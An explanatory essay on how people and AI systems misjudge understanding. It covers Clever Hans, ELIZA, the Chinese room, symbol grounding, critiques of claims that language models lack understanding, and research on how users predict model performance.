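# Recognising what people and AI systems understand, and the risks of getting it wrong

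## What does it mean to misjudge understanding?

Working with AI systems involves judging who understands what. A user decides how far to rely on a chatbot's explanation, a tutoring program estimates what a pupil has grasped, and the pupil forms a view of her own progress. Nobody can observe understanding directly, so these judgements rest on outward signs, such as a right answer or a clear explanation, which can lead people and AI systems to overestimate or underestimate understanding. Teachers and animal psychologists faced this problem long before modern AI. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it harder because they can produce most of the usual signs on demand.

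Misjudgments of understanding can accumulate, as in this invented example. Maya is eleven and believes that a decimal with more digits is always larger. An AI tutor asks her which is larger, 0.45 or 0.3. Her rule leads her to pick 0.45, so the tutor marks her correct and moves her on. She asks why the answer is right and gets a clear paragraph about tenths and hundredths, so she assumes that the tutor has followed her thinking. It has not, because nothing in the exchange brought up her rule. She pastes the paragraph into her homework. The next page has problems on the area of rectangles, which she did alone and understands well enough to explain why doubling one side doubles the area. Her teacher notices the pasted paragraph, decides that AI did all the homework, and sends her back to the start of both topics.

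The tutor was wrong to judge that Maya understands decimals, and Maya was wrong to think the tutor understands her thinking. The teacher made the opposite mistake, judging that Maya doesn't understand area when she does. One more question, whether 0.125 is larger than 0.3, would have exposed the rule she was using for decimals.

Imran and Bulathwela (2026) note in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* that a flawed procedure can produce the right answer by coincidence, and that even frontier models struggle to check a pupil's reasoning when the final answer is correct. Teachers have similar trouble. The university computing instructors studied in *To Police or to Guide* (2026) report that they can no longer tell whether their students are learning.

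### Understanding and its look-alikes

Understanding a subject means grasping how its parts depend on one another, and people show that grasp by using it in new cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a car mechanic who can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and predict how changing one part will affect the others. Some philosophers think this takes special mental abilities, while others think ordinary knowledge already involves them. Since both groups accept that abilities are involved, a test of understanding can look for those abilities without settling the disagreement.

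A person can believe something true without understanding it. Suppose a woman learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. Her belief is true, and she arguably knows why the tides rise and fall. But she cannot say how the moon's pull produces the rise, and the philosopher Duncan Pritchard argues that she would keep asking until she could. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives a larger example, a student who memorises a stack of textbook facts and seems to understand very little. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) describes another student, who crams the night before a test, scores well, and later can neither recall the material nor apply it.

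Maya's answer of 0.45 is correct, but she reached it without understanding. A maths tutor can check whether the characters a pupil typed match the expected ones, whether the number has the right value, or whether the pupil understands the concept. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) treats these as related but distinct targets. Plenty of software checks the value but not the concept.

The feeling of understanding is also an unreliable guide. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and a conspiracy theory can give people that feeling in full.

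Understanding also comes in degrees, and on many accounts a person can understand something while being wrong about parts of it. The philosopher Catherine Elgin gives the example, discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia, of a second-grader who thinks that humans descended from apes. This is strictly false, because humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape. But the child still grasps something about evolution that a classmate who denies it altogether has missed. Stricter philosophers would refuse to call this understanding. So most misjudgements are about how much somebody understands and how far that understanding extends, rather than whether they understand at all.

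### How a language model works

A language model reads text cut into short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how these models are trained and used. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Developers then train the same weights further on sample instructions with good responses and on human preferences between answers. After that, the weights stay fixed during ordinary conversations. To write an answer, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same question can produce different answers. The product around the model usually adds hidden instructions, and often a search engine or other tools, which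 can greatly affect performance. GeneGPT, which connected a language model to online genomics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Claims about what "the model" can do should therefore specify the combination of model and tools.

### Failures of recognition

A failure of recognition occurs when a person, model or institution misjudges what a person or model understands. This includes misjudging one's own understanding. Overattribution means crediting a person or model with understanding they lack, and underattribution means failing to credit them with understanding they have.

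| Who is judged | Too much (overattribution) | Too little (underattribution) |
|---|---|---|
| A model | A visitor gets good directions from a chatbot and assumes it has a coherent map of the city | An editor refuses to let a model check statistics because it "only predicts words", although it catches the errors reliably |
| Another person | The tutor takes Maya's right answer as a grasp of decimals | The teacher puts Maya's work on area down to the chatbot |
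| Oneself | A cyclist is sure they know how the pedals drive the bicycle, until someone asks for a drawing | A student who solves new problems unaided thinks she does not understand, because it never "clicked" |

The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often greatly overestimate their understanding of how bicycles and helicopters work. AI models can also misjudge their own understanding, for instance by stating high confidence in a wrong answer.

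Lin describes two opposite errors about models. Some people treat fluent, sociable prose as evidence of a mind, while others treat next-token prediction as proof that the system has no access to meaning. Neither inference is valid, because both ignore what the system can reliably do.

General suspicion is a poor remedy, since it avoids overestimating some people's understanding by underestimating other people's. Maya's teacher concludes from her use of a chatbot that she learned nothing, but chatbot use alone shows very little about what she learned, because the evidence on AI and learning is mixed. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites a randomised trial of nearly 1,000 secondary-school maths students, in which those with unguided access to AI did far better in practice but worse on an unaided exam in the same session. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning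 Impact of Generative AI* (2026), however, students who were free to use AI while studying unfamiliar material learned more than students who had only traditional resources.

### Why a sign can work for people and fail for machines

A proxy is an observable sign from which someone infers understanding, such as an exam answer, a definition, a worked solution or a confident tone. Even two people who know each other well can only judge each other's understanding through proxies.

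How much a proxy is worth depends on how often it turns up *without* understanding. Probability theory makes this exact:

odds of understanding after seeing the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if they understand ÷ chance of the sign if they do not)

Suppose 95 in 100 people who understand inflation can explain it clearly, but only 5 in 100 of those who do not understand it can. A clear explanation is then 19 times as likely from someone who understands, so a teacher who began at even odds ends up 95% sure. Now take a language model whose training text included thousands of explanations of inflation. It might produce a clear one 99 times in 100 whether or not it could work out the effects of inflation in an unfamiliar economy. A clear explanation would then be about equally likely in either case, so it would not be evidence for or against the model's understanding.

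The inference is usually sound with people. The philosopher Cheryl Chen says in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* that among humans, expressing a thought implies understanding it. We assume that someone who remarks on the rain knows about weather and has felt rain. Human abilities also tend to occur together, partly because human memory is limited. A person who could give correct directions between any two points in Manhattan would almost have to know the layout, because nobody could memorise that many routes.

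A machine could give correct answers through something closer to memorising than understanding. Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, and his colleagues trained a model on street directions around Manhattan and then asked it for routes. Its directions were accurate 99% of the time, but when the team tried to reconstruct the map they implied, they found invented roads, leaps across Central Park and diagonal lines through the street grid. Vafa concludes that the model had no real conception of Manhattan. That seems right for this model, though other models might do better. Vafa also offers evidence on the other side. Language models can give a workable order for stacking a marble, a beach ball, a stove pot and a patch of grass, even though the question was presumably not in their training data.

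Proxies that researchers design for machines can also fail. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (2026) tested one that measures whether a model's repeated summaries of the same program agree. In some cases the measure picked up what the paper calls an illusion of understanding rather than true comprehension, since a model can be consistently wrong. Other researchers start with questions that would be good proxies for understanding in people, and count the errors a model makes after passing them. They call the questions keystones and the errors potemkins.

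### Clever Hans

The best-known case of right answers with the wrong cause is Hans, a horse exhibited by a Mr von Osten in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his foot and seemed to read, spell and tell the date. Von Osten believed in the horse's abilities, and so did several careful observers. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in *Clever Hans* that the horse was responding to small movements his questioners made without realising it.

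His main method was to alternate trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, 98% of his answers were right if the questioner knew the number and 8% if not. To test addition, two men each whispered a number in his ear, so that only the horse could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the men repeated the tests knowing the sums, he got 29 of 31 right.

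Pfungst then looked for how Hans was getting the answers. With large blinders on, Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Pfungst watched closely and saw that questioners involuntarily leaned forward very slightly after asking, which set the horse tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly at the right count, which stopped him. When a questioner suppressed these movements, Hans failed, and anyone who learned to make them on purpose could get him to tap any number they chose.

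In an earlier test, Hans wore smaller blinders, and observers often could not tell whether he had peered round the edge. He was right in 72% of those doubtful trials. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse could not see. Counted that way, Hans was right just over half the time without visual help, which looks like real arithmetic. The result depended on whether the blinders had actually blocked his view.

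### ELIZA

The trouble with ELIZA, an early conversation program, lay mostly in its audience rather than in the source of the answers, as it had with Hans. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that scanned a typed sentence for keywords and rearranged it by rule. One rule turned any sentence of the form "I am X" into "How long have you been X?" If the program found no keyword, it printed a stock remark such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords.

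ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, a shrewd choice because a therapist can respond to a story about a boat trip with "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant. The patient assumes the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum argued that the speaker supplies the knowledge and insight the program seems to have. He reported that some users were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum wanted to build a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret each other, not a chatbot. On that account, ELIZA's fame was in a sense an example of the misinterpretation it was meant to help study.

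This tendency is now called the ELIZA effect. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), following Douglas Hofstadter, defines it as attributing far more complicated processes and abilities to a conversational system than is warranted. The effect concerns how readers interpret a system, so it is no evidence that a modern language model works like ELIZA, which had no training and kept almost nothing of what users typed.

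Weizenbaum also proposed that drawing valid conclusions from what one hears is a better proxy for understanding than keeping a conversation going. If a man says he is unmarried and later mentions his wife, a listener who understands will guess that he is widowed, divorced or perhaps confused, which ELIZA could not do.

### Two different questions

It is easy to confuse whether a system understands with what its performance shows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says the field "remains deeply divided" on whether a language model can understand anything. What a given performance shows is a narrower question that experiments can often answer. Pfungst discovered that the horse's answers depended on a nod without needing a theory of animal minds. Likewise, two people who disagree completely about machine understanding can agree that Vafa's model gives good directions but has an inaccurate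 map.

Lin keeps the word but narrows it to functional understanding, which concerns what a system can reliably do across tasks and makes no claim about experience. Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, reserves the word understanding for people. The paper asks when and why users treat a model's reading of a text as authoritative, and advises them to treat it as a proposal instead. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), however, argues that people use the concept to decide where to place their trust, and that those who refuse to apply it to models end up reintroducing it under another name. For example, a lawyer with a chatbot's summary of a contract wants to know whether the chatbot will still be right about a clause she has not asked about yet, and she needs some word for that ability even if she avoids calling it understanding.

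## Can a language model understand anything?

Researchers are almost evenly split on whether a language model can understand anything. In 2023 Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer reported on a survey of 480 specialists in language technology, in which 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some nontrivial sense. Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what understanding is. Some people think a machine that only manipulates symbols cannot understand, however good its answers. Others think understanding consists of abilities, so a machine with enough of them understands. Still others suspect that models have an unfamiliar kind of understanding, with a combination of strengths and gaps not found in people.

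### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Such a program could use a stored outline of what happens in restaurants to infer that he did not eat the hamburger, even though this was not stated in the story. Some researchers concluded that such programs literally understood the stories.

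The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined doing the program's job by hand, in Chinese, which he could not read. People outside a locked room pass him sheets of Chinese writing. An English rulebook tells him which shapes to pass back in response to which shapes. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he has no idea that the story is about a hamburger. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it does not understand the story either. (*Agentic Large Language Models* finds Western bias in the choice of Chinese as the unintelligible language. Any script the man cannot read would do.)

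Searle argued that running a program could never be enough by itself for thinking, because a program handles symbols by their shape, and a symbol's shape does not determine its meaning. He accepted that machines can think, since he counted brains as machines.

The most common objection to Searle's argument is that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese, and the man is only one part of it, like a computer's processor. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, leave the room and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

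David Cole's version of the objection is harder to answer. In it, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, we ask the room in Chinese how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers will not describe Searle, whose memories and opinions play no part in producing them. If running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than Searle, so his not understanding Chinese is no evidence that it is missing. This seems right, and it leaves Searle with the weaker conclusion that whoever carries out a program need not understand what it is about. But it gives no reason to think that the room does understand, and Searle had a point when he complained that his critics simply assumed this.

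Other critics distrust the intuition behind the story. Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and decides that light cannot be electromagnetic waves, when the magnet is simply moving far too slowly to produce visible light. A man with a rulebook would be too slow as well. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic steps per token, so at one step a second he would take about 6,000 years to produce each token. Intuitions about such a slow process are not very reliable, but as the philosopher Tim Maudlin pointed out, slowness alone does not rule understanding in or out.

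### Words and the world

The psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, turned Searle's complaint into a problem that somebody might solve. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would go from word to word without ever finding out what any of them is about. Harnad proposed tying some words directly to the senses. A learner stores likenesses of the horses she sees, which let her tell one horse from another, and picks out the features that separate horses from everything else. Once she can recognise horses and stripes, learning that a zebra is a horse with stripes is enough for her to recognise the first zebra she meets. The blog post *Steven Harnad*, about one of his later talks, reports that only a minimal set of words would need this direct link, since definitions could supply the rest.

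*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's original target was symbolic AI, systems like Schank's that follow explicit rules. He proposed neural networks, which include language models, as part of the solution. But a network trained only on text has no senses, so the problem arises again in a new form. In *Language writ large*, a dialogue with ChatGPT published in 2025, Harnad grants that the model can do an astonishing amount with language. He denies that it understands, both because it has no direct link between its words and the things they name and because it does not *feel* like anything for it to understand a sentence.

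Harnad thinks a robot's case is different from a chatbot's. Searle could run a chatbot's whole program himself, but he could not become a robot by following its program, because seeing and moving are not just computation. Searle disagreed, arguing that a camera would merely send the man in the room more symbols he could not read.

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) presents a thought experiment related to Harnad's dictionary, called the octopus test. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it becomes so good at predicting replies that it cuts the line and takes over one side of the conversation. It handles small talk well. But when a bear chases the remaining islander, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what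 bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning, which they define as the relation between words and what speakers use them to communicate.

The bear example has become less convincing. Bender and Koller put the islander's question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and got useless replies. Current chatbots give sensible advice, because people have written a great deal about bears and sticks. A defender can fairly say that the octopus had only two castaways to listen to. But that would mean the octopus fails because it lacks text, which a bigger model fixes, and not because it lacks contact with the world. The claim that form can never yield meaning might still be true, but it needs a different argument.

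*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is largely about the problems with ever larger models and poorly documented training data, but it also gave the sceptical view its slogan. It describes a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches together bits of language according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. People in conversation build up a shared picture of the subject and of what each of them knows. On the paper's account, readers treat a model's text the same way and, like ELIZA's users, supply the meaning themselves.

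That explains well why fluent text would seem meaningful even if the model had learned nothing about meaning, but it is not evidence that this is so. Training rewards a model for predicting words, and the open question is what it has to learn to predict them well.

### Understanding as ability

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, much as anything that holds a door open is a doorstop. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the best-known test of this kind for whether a system has beliefs. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but either would take far too long. The practical method is to assume that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, and to ask what a sensible player would do. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He held that if the stance reliably predicts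 what a system will do, across many situations and where simpler descriptions fail, there is no further fact about whether the system *really* has beliefs.

Suppose a model reads that Ann left her keys in a drawer and that Sam moved them to a coat while she was out. If we treat the model as understanding the story, we expect it to say that Ann will look in the drawer and be puzzled, and that she would not be puzzled if Sam had sent her a message saying where the keys were. For Dennett, the model understands the story if its answers keep meeting such expectations when somebody varies the details. A model whose answers go wrong when the drawer is changed to a glass box understands less than it seemed to.

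Searle thought that attributing beliefs this freely led to absurdity. The computer scientist John McCarthy had written that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and Searle replied that a theory of mind has failed if it cannot distinguish us from "the hunk of metal on the wall". Dennett accepted that there is no sharp line between thermostats and people, but he thought the difference in degree was enormous, because we can predict almost everything about a thermostat without the intentional stance. He was still wary of chatbots, and in 2023 he warned in *The Atlantic* against what he called "counterfeit people".

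Functionalists can also point out that we judge whether other people understand by their behaviour, so refusing to judge machines the same way looks like prejudice. Searle answered that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. Critics find this answer too short, because if understanding is something beyond everything a person can do, it is hard to see how we learned to apply the word to one another.

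Language models have given this side new confidence. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* calls them fatal to the Chinese room argument. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill made a more detailed case in 2022, based on the theory that a concept gets its meaning largely from its role among other concepts. Someone understands "widow" by connecting it with marriage, death and inheritance, and couldn't learn the concept just by looking at widows. Searle's rulebook matched shapes, but a language model learns a great many such connections from how people use words, so it may have learned part of what the words mean.

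*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that models implement these connections but denies that this gives their internal states the meaning of human concepts. It argues that human concepts rest on bodily experience and social practice, and that a model avoids the grounding problem by relying on text whose writers had already solved it. This is plausible for "hot" or "heavy", less obvious for "widow", and hardly obvious at all for "prime number". The two sides also disagree about whether concepts need that sort of support in the first place, so the reply restates the sceptical position more than it defends it.

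### An unfamiliar kind

Mitchell and Krakauer set a demanding standard for understanding, which *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) summarises as causal knowledge about concepts, where concepts are mental models of things in the world and of oneself. They also thought the debate might be assuming too few kinds of understanding. A huge statistical model may do best on problems that require enormous stores of recorded knowledge, while human understanding may do best where information is limited but strong causes are at work. It may therefore make little sense to ask which of them is real understanding.

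Later writers have tried to describe what an unfamiliar kind of understanding would look like. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder compares a chatbot's grasp of language to people's grasp of quantum mechanics, where physicists can use the equations to make predictions without deeply understanding why they are as they are. Lin says that models have rich internal representations and can apply what they have learned in one field to another, but that they lack unified beliefs, intentions and consciousness.

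*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* asks instead whether any single thing in a model could do the understanding. It imagines a trial heard by a series of panels, each of which leaves notes for the next. The final verdict may be well reasoned even though no single juror followed the whole case. A language model similarly passes its work through many layers, each with several mechanisms running in parallel. One mechanism might track what causes what while another relies on a superficial cue, and both contribute to the same answer. If so, the question of whether the model understands may have no single answer, even for one sentence.

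Searle anticipated this reply. He agreed that understanding has degrees, since he understood English well, French less well and German even less. But he thought this didn't help the computer, whose understanding was "not just (like my understanding of German) partial or incomplete; it is zero". He is right if the Chinese room argument works, but otherwise he has only asserted that the computer understands nothing. A better objection to talk of other kinds of understanding is that it can become empty praise for any system that does something impressive in a strange way. Such talk is useful only if its supporters say in advance what the unfamiliar kind of understanding should be good and bad at.

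### Seven fault lines

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) is the most systematic recent attempt to list what language models lack. It divides human judgement into seven stages and argues that a model does something different at each stage, even when it reaches the same conclusion as a person.

| Fault line | What people have and models lack, on this account | Main support offered |
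|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Judgement that starts from the senses and from other people | Models trail people at recognising sarcasm, especially in noisy or culturally subtle talk |
| Parsing | A view of the whole situation, where models cut text into tokens | Odd splits, such as "therapist" into "the rapist", and mishandled negations |
| Experience | Memories of events, and an early sense of how objects and minds behave | Models fail tests of intuitive physics and of tracking what others believe |
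| Motivation | Goals and feelings | A description of how models compute |
| Causality | Reasoning from causes, where models use correlations | Performance drops on unseen or hypothetical causal relations |
| Metacognition | An ability to notice doubt and hold back | Models state falsehoods with confidence |
| Value | Something at stake in being right | A description of how models compute |

The best evidence concerns causality. If a model handles familiar causes well but does much worse when the causes are new or hypothetical, it was probably relying on associations from its training text. But if it had no causal knowledge at all, we should expect its performance to fall to the level of guessing, and a smaller drop doesn't show that. The size of the drop also varies between models, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues draw a conclusion about all of them.

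The paper's evidence on grounding and parsing comes from unequal comparisons. On grounding, it compares a model that has only the transcript of a quarrel with people who also hear the voice and see the face. The paper argues that the voice and face would let people catch the threat in "say that again and see what happens", which the model may well miss. But a person with only the transcript would lack those cues too. On parsing, the paper compares the end result of human perception with the first step of a model's processing. Splitting text into tokens involves no more interpretation than light landing on a retina, and any interpreting a model does comes afterwards.

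The evidence on experience is mixed. The models that researchers tested had gaps in intuitive physics, which later models might close. A model's lack of personal memories is a more lasting difference, but it is unclear why that should matter for understanding. People with severe amnesia can lose the ability to remember events and still understand language.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues go too far on metacognition. They hold that models lack it "entirely" because a model must always produce some output. A model does always produce some output, but that output can be "I don't know". They dismiss such remarks as mere wording, with no internal signal of confidence behind it. This can be tested by checking whether a model says "I don't know" more often about questions it would get wrong. They also accept that a model's outputs can be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it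 is right. It is hard to see how a model could be calibrated without tracking anything about its own reliability.

The claims about motivation and value are closer to definitions than to findings. The paper grants that training on human feedback makes a model behave as if it had preferences, but says this creates no internal states resembling desires. It describes no experiment that could have shown otherwise. If the claim is true by definition, no discovery about a model can support it or count against it. Reserving a word by definition is legitimate, and Razeghi does so openly with "understanding".

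Quattrociocchi and colleagues base much of their confidence on describing text generation as a random walk from token to token. The walk has no built-in preference for true paths over false ones, so they conclude that a model has no beliefs and does not evaluate anything. The description is accurate for the output, but it leaves out how the model computes the probabilities at each step, which depend on everything written so far. One could also describe a physicist's lecture as a path from word to word, with probabilities for each next word, and this would not be evidence that she doesn't understand physics.

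The seven differences also look weaker once a model has tools, images or feedback. The paper discusses all three and concludes that they make a system more convincing without making it more knowing. It argues that a model given images receives a processed version of the picture instead of exploring the world with a body. In *Can ChatGPT Be Grounded Top-Down?*, a post on Harnad's blog, ChatGPT summarises his similar view that adding sensors to a finished language model is no substitute for learning categories from experience first. This is a serious point about how such systems learn, but they no longer "begin from text alone".

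Tools make a bigger difference, because they give a model a way to test a claim and withdraw it, which the paper says it lacks. A model can write a program, run it, read the error message and correct its mistake. Whether or not it believes anything, it has then tested a claim against something it did not control and revised its program when the claim failed. Feedback training also gives errors consequences for the model, since they change its weights, but only until training ends. The paper's case is therefore strongest against a model answering from its weights alone, and most people no longer use models that way for serious work.

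### Epistemia

Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the term Epistemia for the condition in which plausible wording takes the place of judgement. A patient asks a model about a rash, gets a clear and confident paragraph, and comes away feeling that she knows what the rash is. A search engine would at least have given her several pages to compare. On this account, the harm occurs even when the paragraph is correct, because neither she nor the model has weighed the evidence.

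The term "Epistemia" covers two different ideas. The 2025 paper says it is a matter of architecture and "not a psychological quirk". Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, an article by Quattrociocchi for general readers, calls it a flaw in how people interpret models. The psychological version is much easier to accept than the architectural one, which requires all seven fault lines to hold. People do tend to read fluency and confidence as signs of accuracy, and they could stop checking answers whether or not models understand anything.

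The article also describes an experiment in which 50 people and six language models rated the credibility of news sources and explained their ratings. The models often agreed with the people, but the people referred to facts, past events and experience, while the models' justifications reflected patterns of language. This is decent evidence that agreement in ratings can hide different reasons. It is weaker evidence about how the models reached their ratings, since a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer.

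### What understanding requires

Philosophers who study human understanding offer a way to tell which of these differences matter. Jonathan Kvanvig argues that to understand a subject is to grasp how a body of information fits together, including what explains what, and to hold mostly true beliefs about it. A model can plainly store a lot of mostly true information. We can test whether that information fits together, and models have sometimes done badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT said it understood English words, then agreed a few minutes later that it lacked genuine comprehension. Kvanvig's condition about beliefs is harder to apply, because Searle and Dennett disagree about whether models have beliefs.

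Stephen Grimm treats understanding as a kind of knowledge of causes. Someone who understands why bread rises can work out how the loaf would change if the kitchen were colder or the baker forgot the sugar. A model could show this ability if it were tested on cases that recipe books don't already cover. Grimm's account is the easiest of those here to turn into a test. On his account, whether a model understands something depends mainly on whether it knows the causes.

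Catherine Elgin is more lenient about truth, because physicists understand gases partly through the ideal gas law, which falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. She also replaces belief with acceptance, roughly a readiness to use a claim as a premise in reasoning or action aimed at finding something out. Acceptance is easier to ascribe to a machine than belief, though a sceptic will say that a model is not trying to find anything out. Elgin further requires understanding to respond to evidence. A model can change its answer when a user shows it a counterexample, but unless the product gives it memory, it will make the same mistake in the next conversation.

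None of these accounts lists a body, personal memories or a stake in the outcome as a condition of understanding. If these accounts are right, models could differ from people in grounding, experience, motivation and value, and those differences would not settle whether models understand. The accounts may not apply to models, though, because Kvanvig, Grimm and Elgin were writing about people and could take for granted that anyone who grasped something had a mind.

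### What a test could settle

Several of these disagreements are partly about what models will be able to do. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that greater scale brings more fluency but no causal understanding, while functionalists have no reason to expect such a limit. Researchers could test this by writing new problems in which the usual correlations fail, keeping them out of the training data, and giving them to successive generations of models. If scores stay flat while fluency improves, the sceptics have a strong case. If scores keep rising towards those of human experts, it is hard to say what the missing causal models were needed for.

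The question of grounding also leads to predictions. People seldom write down whether a particular lopsided mug will stand on a sloping tray. If contact with the world matters, a model trained only on text, however much, should keep doing worse on such problems than one that has learned by seeing and handling things. If meaning comes mostly from the connections between words, the gap should be small or should shrink as the amount of text grows. Harnad would add that the timing of sensory experience matters, so a robot that learned its first words by handling objects should do better than a language model given a camera after it was trained.

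If language models have an unfamiliar kind of understanding, we should expect them to have some abilities without others that usually accompany them in people. For example, a model might explain a concept at graduate level and then fail to apply it in an easy case. If models' mix of abilities becomes more like people's as they improve, there will be less reason to think they have a separate kind of understanding.

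No test can settle certain other disagreements. Searle stipulated that the answers from his room were "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's, so no conversation could count against him. Nor could anything researchers found inside the system, since he would regard any program as more symbol shuffling. Harnad holds that understanding has a felt side, and he says that no test of what a system does can detect feeling. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes a similar verdict by O'Connor, who asked whether language models really take part in our language games and concluded that behaviour alone cannot decide it. Tests also can't settle the dispute over the architectural version of Epistemia, because it is supposed to persist however accurate and well calibrated the answers become.

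Some people conclude that the debate is pointless. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* calls them "indifferentists", since they don't mind how a model produces its outputs as long as they get the ones they want. But nobody has seen all the outputs. Two chatbots may give the same answers to 200 questions about tax and different answers to the next one, because one has been matching the wording of old questions and the other has worked out how the rules interact. A test can find that difference, which matters to anyone filing a tax return. If the two chatbots gave the same answer to every possible question, Searle and Dennett could still disagree about whether either of them understood tax, but the taxpayer would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

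## Why do people credit models with too much or too little?

Someone choosing a chatbot to help with her tax return sees a few of its answers and has to guess how good the rest will be. Everyone who uses a language model makes guesses like this. These go wrong partly because people use one answer to predict how well the model will do on the next, as they would with a person. People also respond to things that have little to do with accuracy, such as the length of an answer or a video describing the model as a companion.

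### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for how people judge, from a model's answer to one question, how likely it is to get another right. People who see a model answer college physics questions correctly may expect it to manage elementary maths, but they will probably conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

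These guesses affect how well a model performs in practice, because people choose what to ask it. A benchmark puts the same questions to every model. A user hands over only the questions she thinks a model can answer, and those may differ from one model to another. Vafa and colleagues define performance on the questions people hand over as

performance = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x)), summed over all questions x

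Here f is the model, h(x | f) is the share of the model's use that goes to question x, and t(x, f(x)) is 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. A benchmark uses the same h for every model, so a model that correctly answers every question its rival does cannot score lower than the rival. It can score lower when people choose the questions, because h may then differ between models.

The paper's example has two models for mathematics and 100 questions on each of three topics: arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. The user correctly works out that the weaker model can do only arithmetic, and uses it for nothing else. She sees the better model solve problems in multivariable calculus and wrongly assumes that it can also do single-variable calculus, which students learn first.

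| | Arithmetic | Single-variable calculus | Multivariable calculus | Correct, of those handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 100 of 100 | Not asked | Not asked | 100 of 100 (100%) |
| Better model | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 200 of 300 (67%) |

The user may still be better off despite the lower percentage. Compared with the weaker model, the better one gives her 100 more right answers and 100 more wrong ones. She has probably gained if a wrong answer only wastes a minute, but she would have done better with the weaker model if a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps. Vafa and colleagues prove that some pattern of use will produce such a reversal for any pair of models like this, as long as neither is perfect or hopeless. The proof does not show how often people's choices follow such a pattern.

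To find out how people generalise, the team ran an online survey. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's estimates, so the team used an algorithm to search for pairs that would. The team collected 18,972 judgements.

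The judgements were fairly predictable. The team trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to tell which pairs would change people's minds. Given one pair that did and one that did not, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-4 working from ten examples. BERT's predictions also suggest that people are more likely to revise their estimates after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average predicted chances of 46% and 32%.

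The paper's best-known finding is that more capable models can do worse where mistakes do serious harm. The team used BERT to stand in for people's beliefs, put the same questions to eight models, and scored how well the beliefs matched the results. For a user who relies on a model whenever she is more than 50% sure it will be right, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and a small model called Alpaca scored lowest, at 0.466. For a user who needs to be 99% sure, Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392, and GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379.

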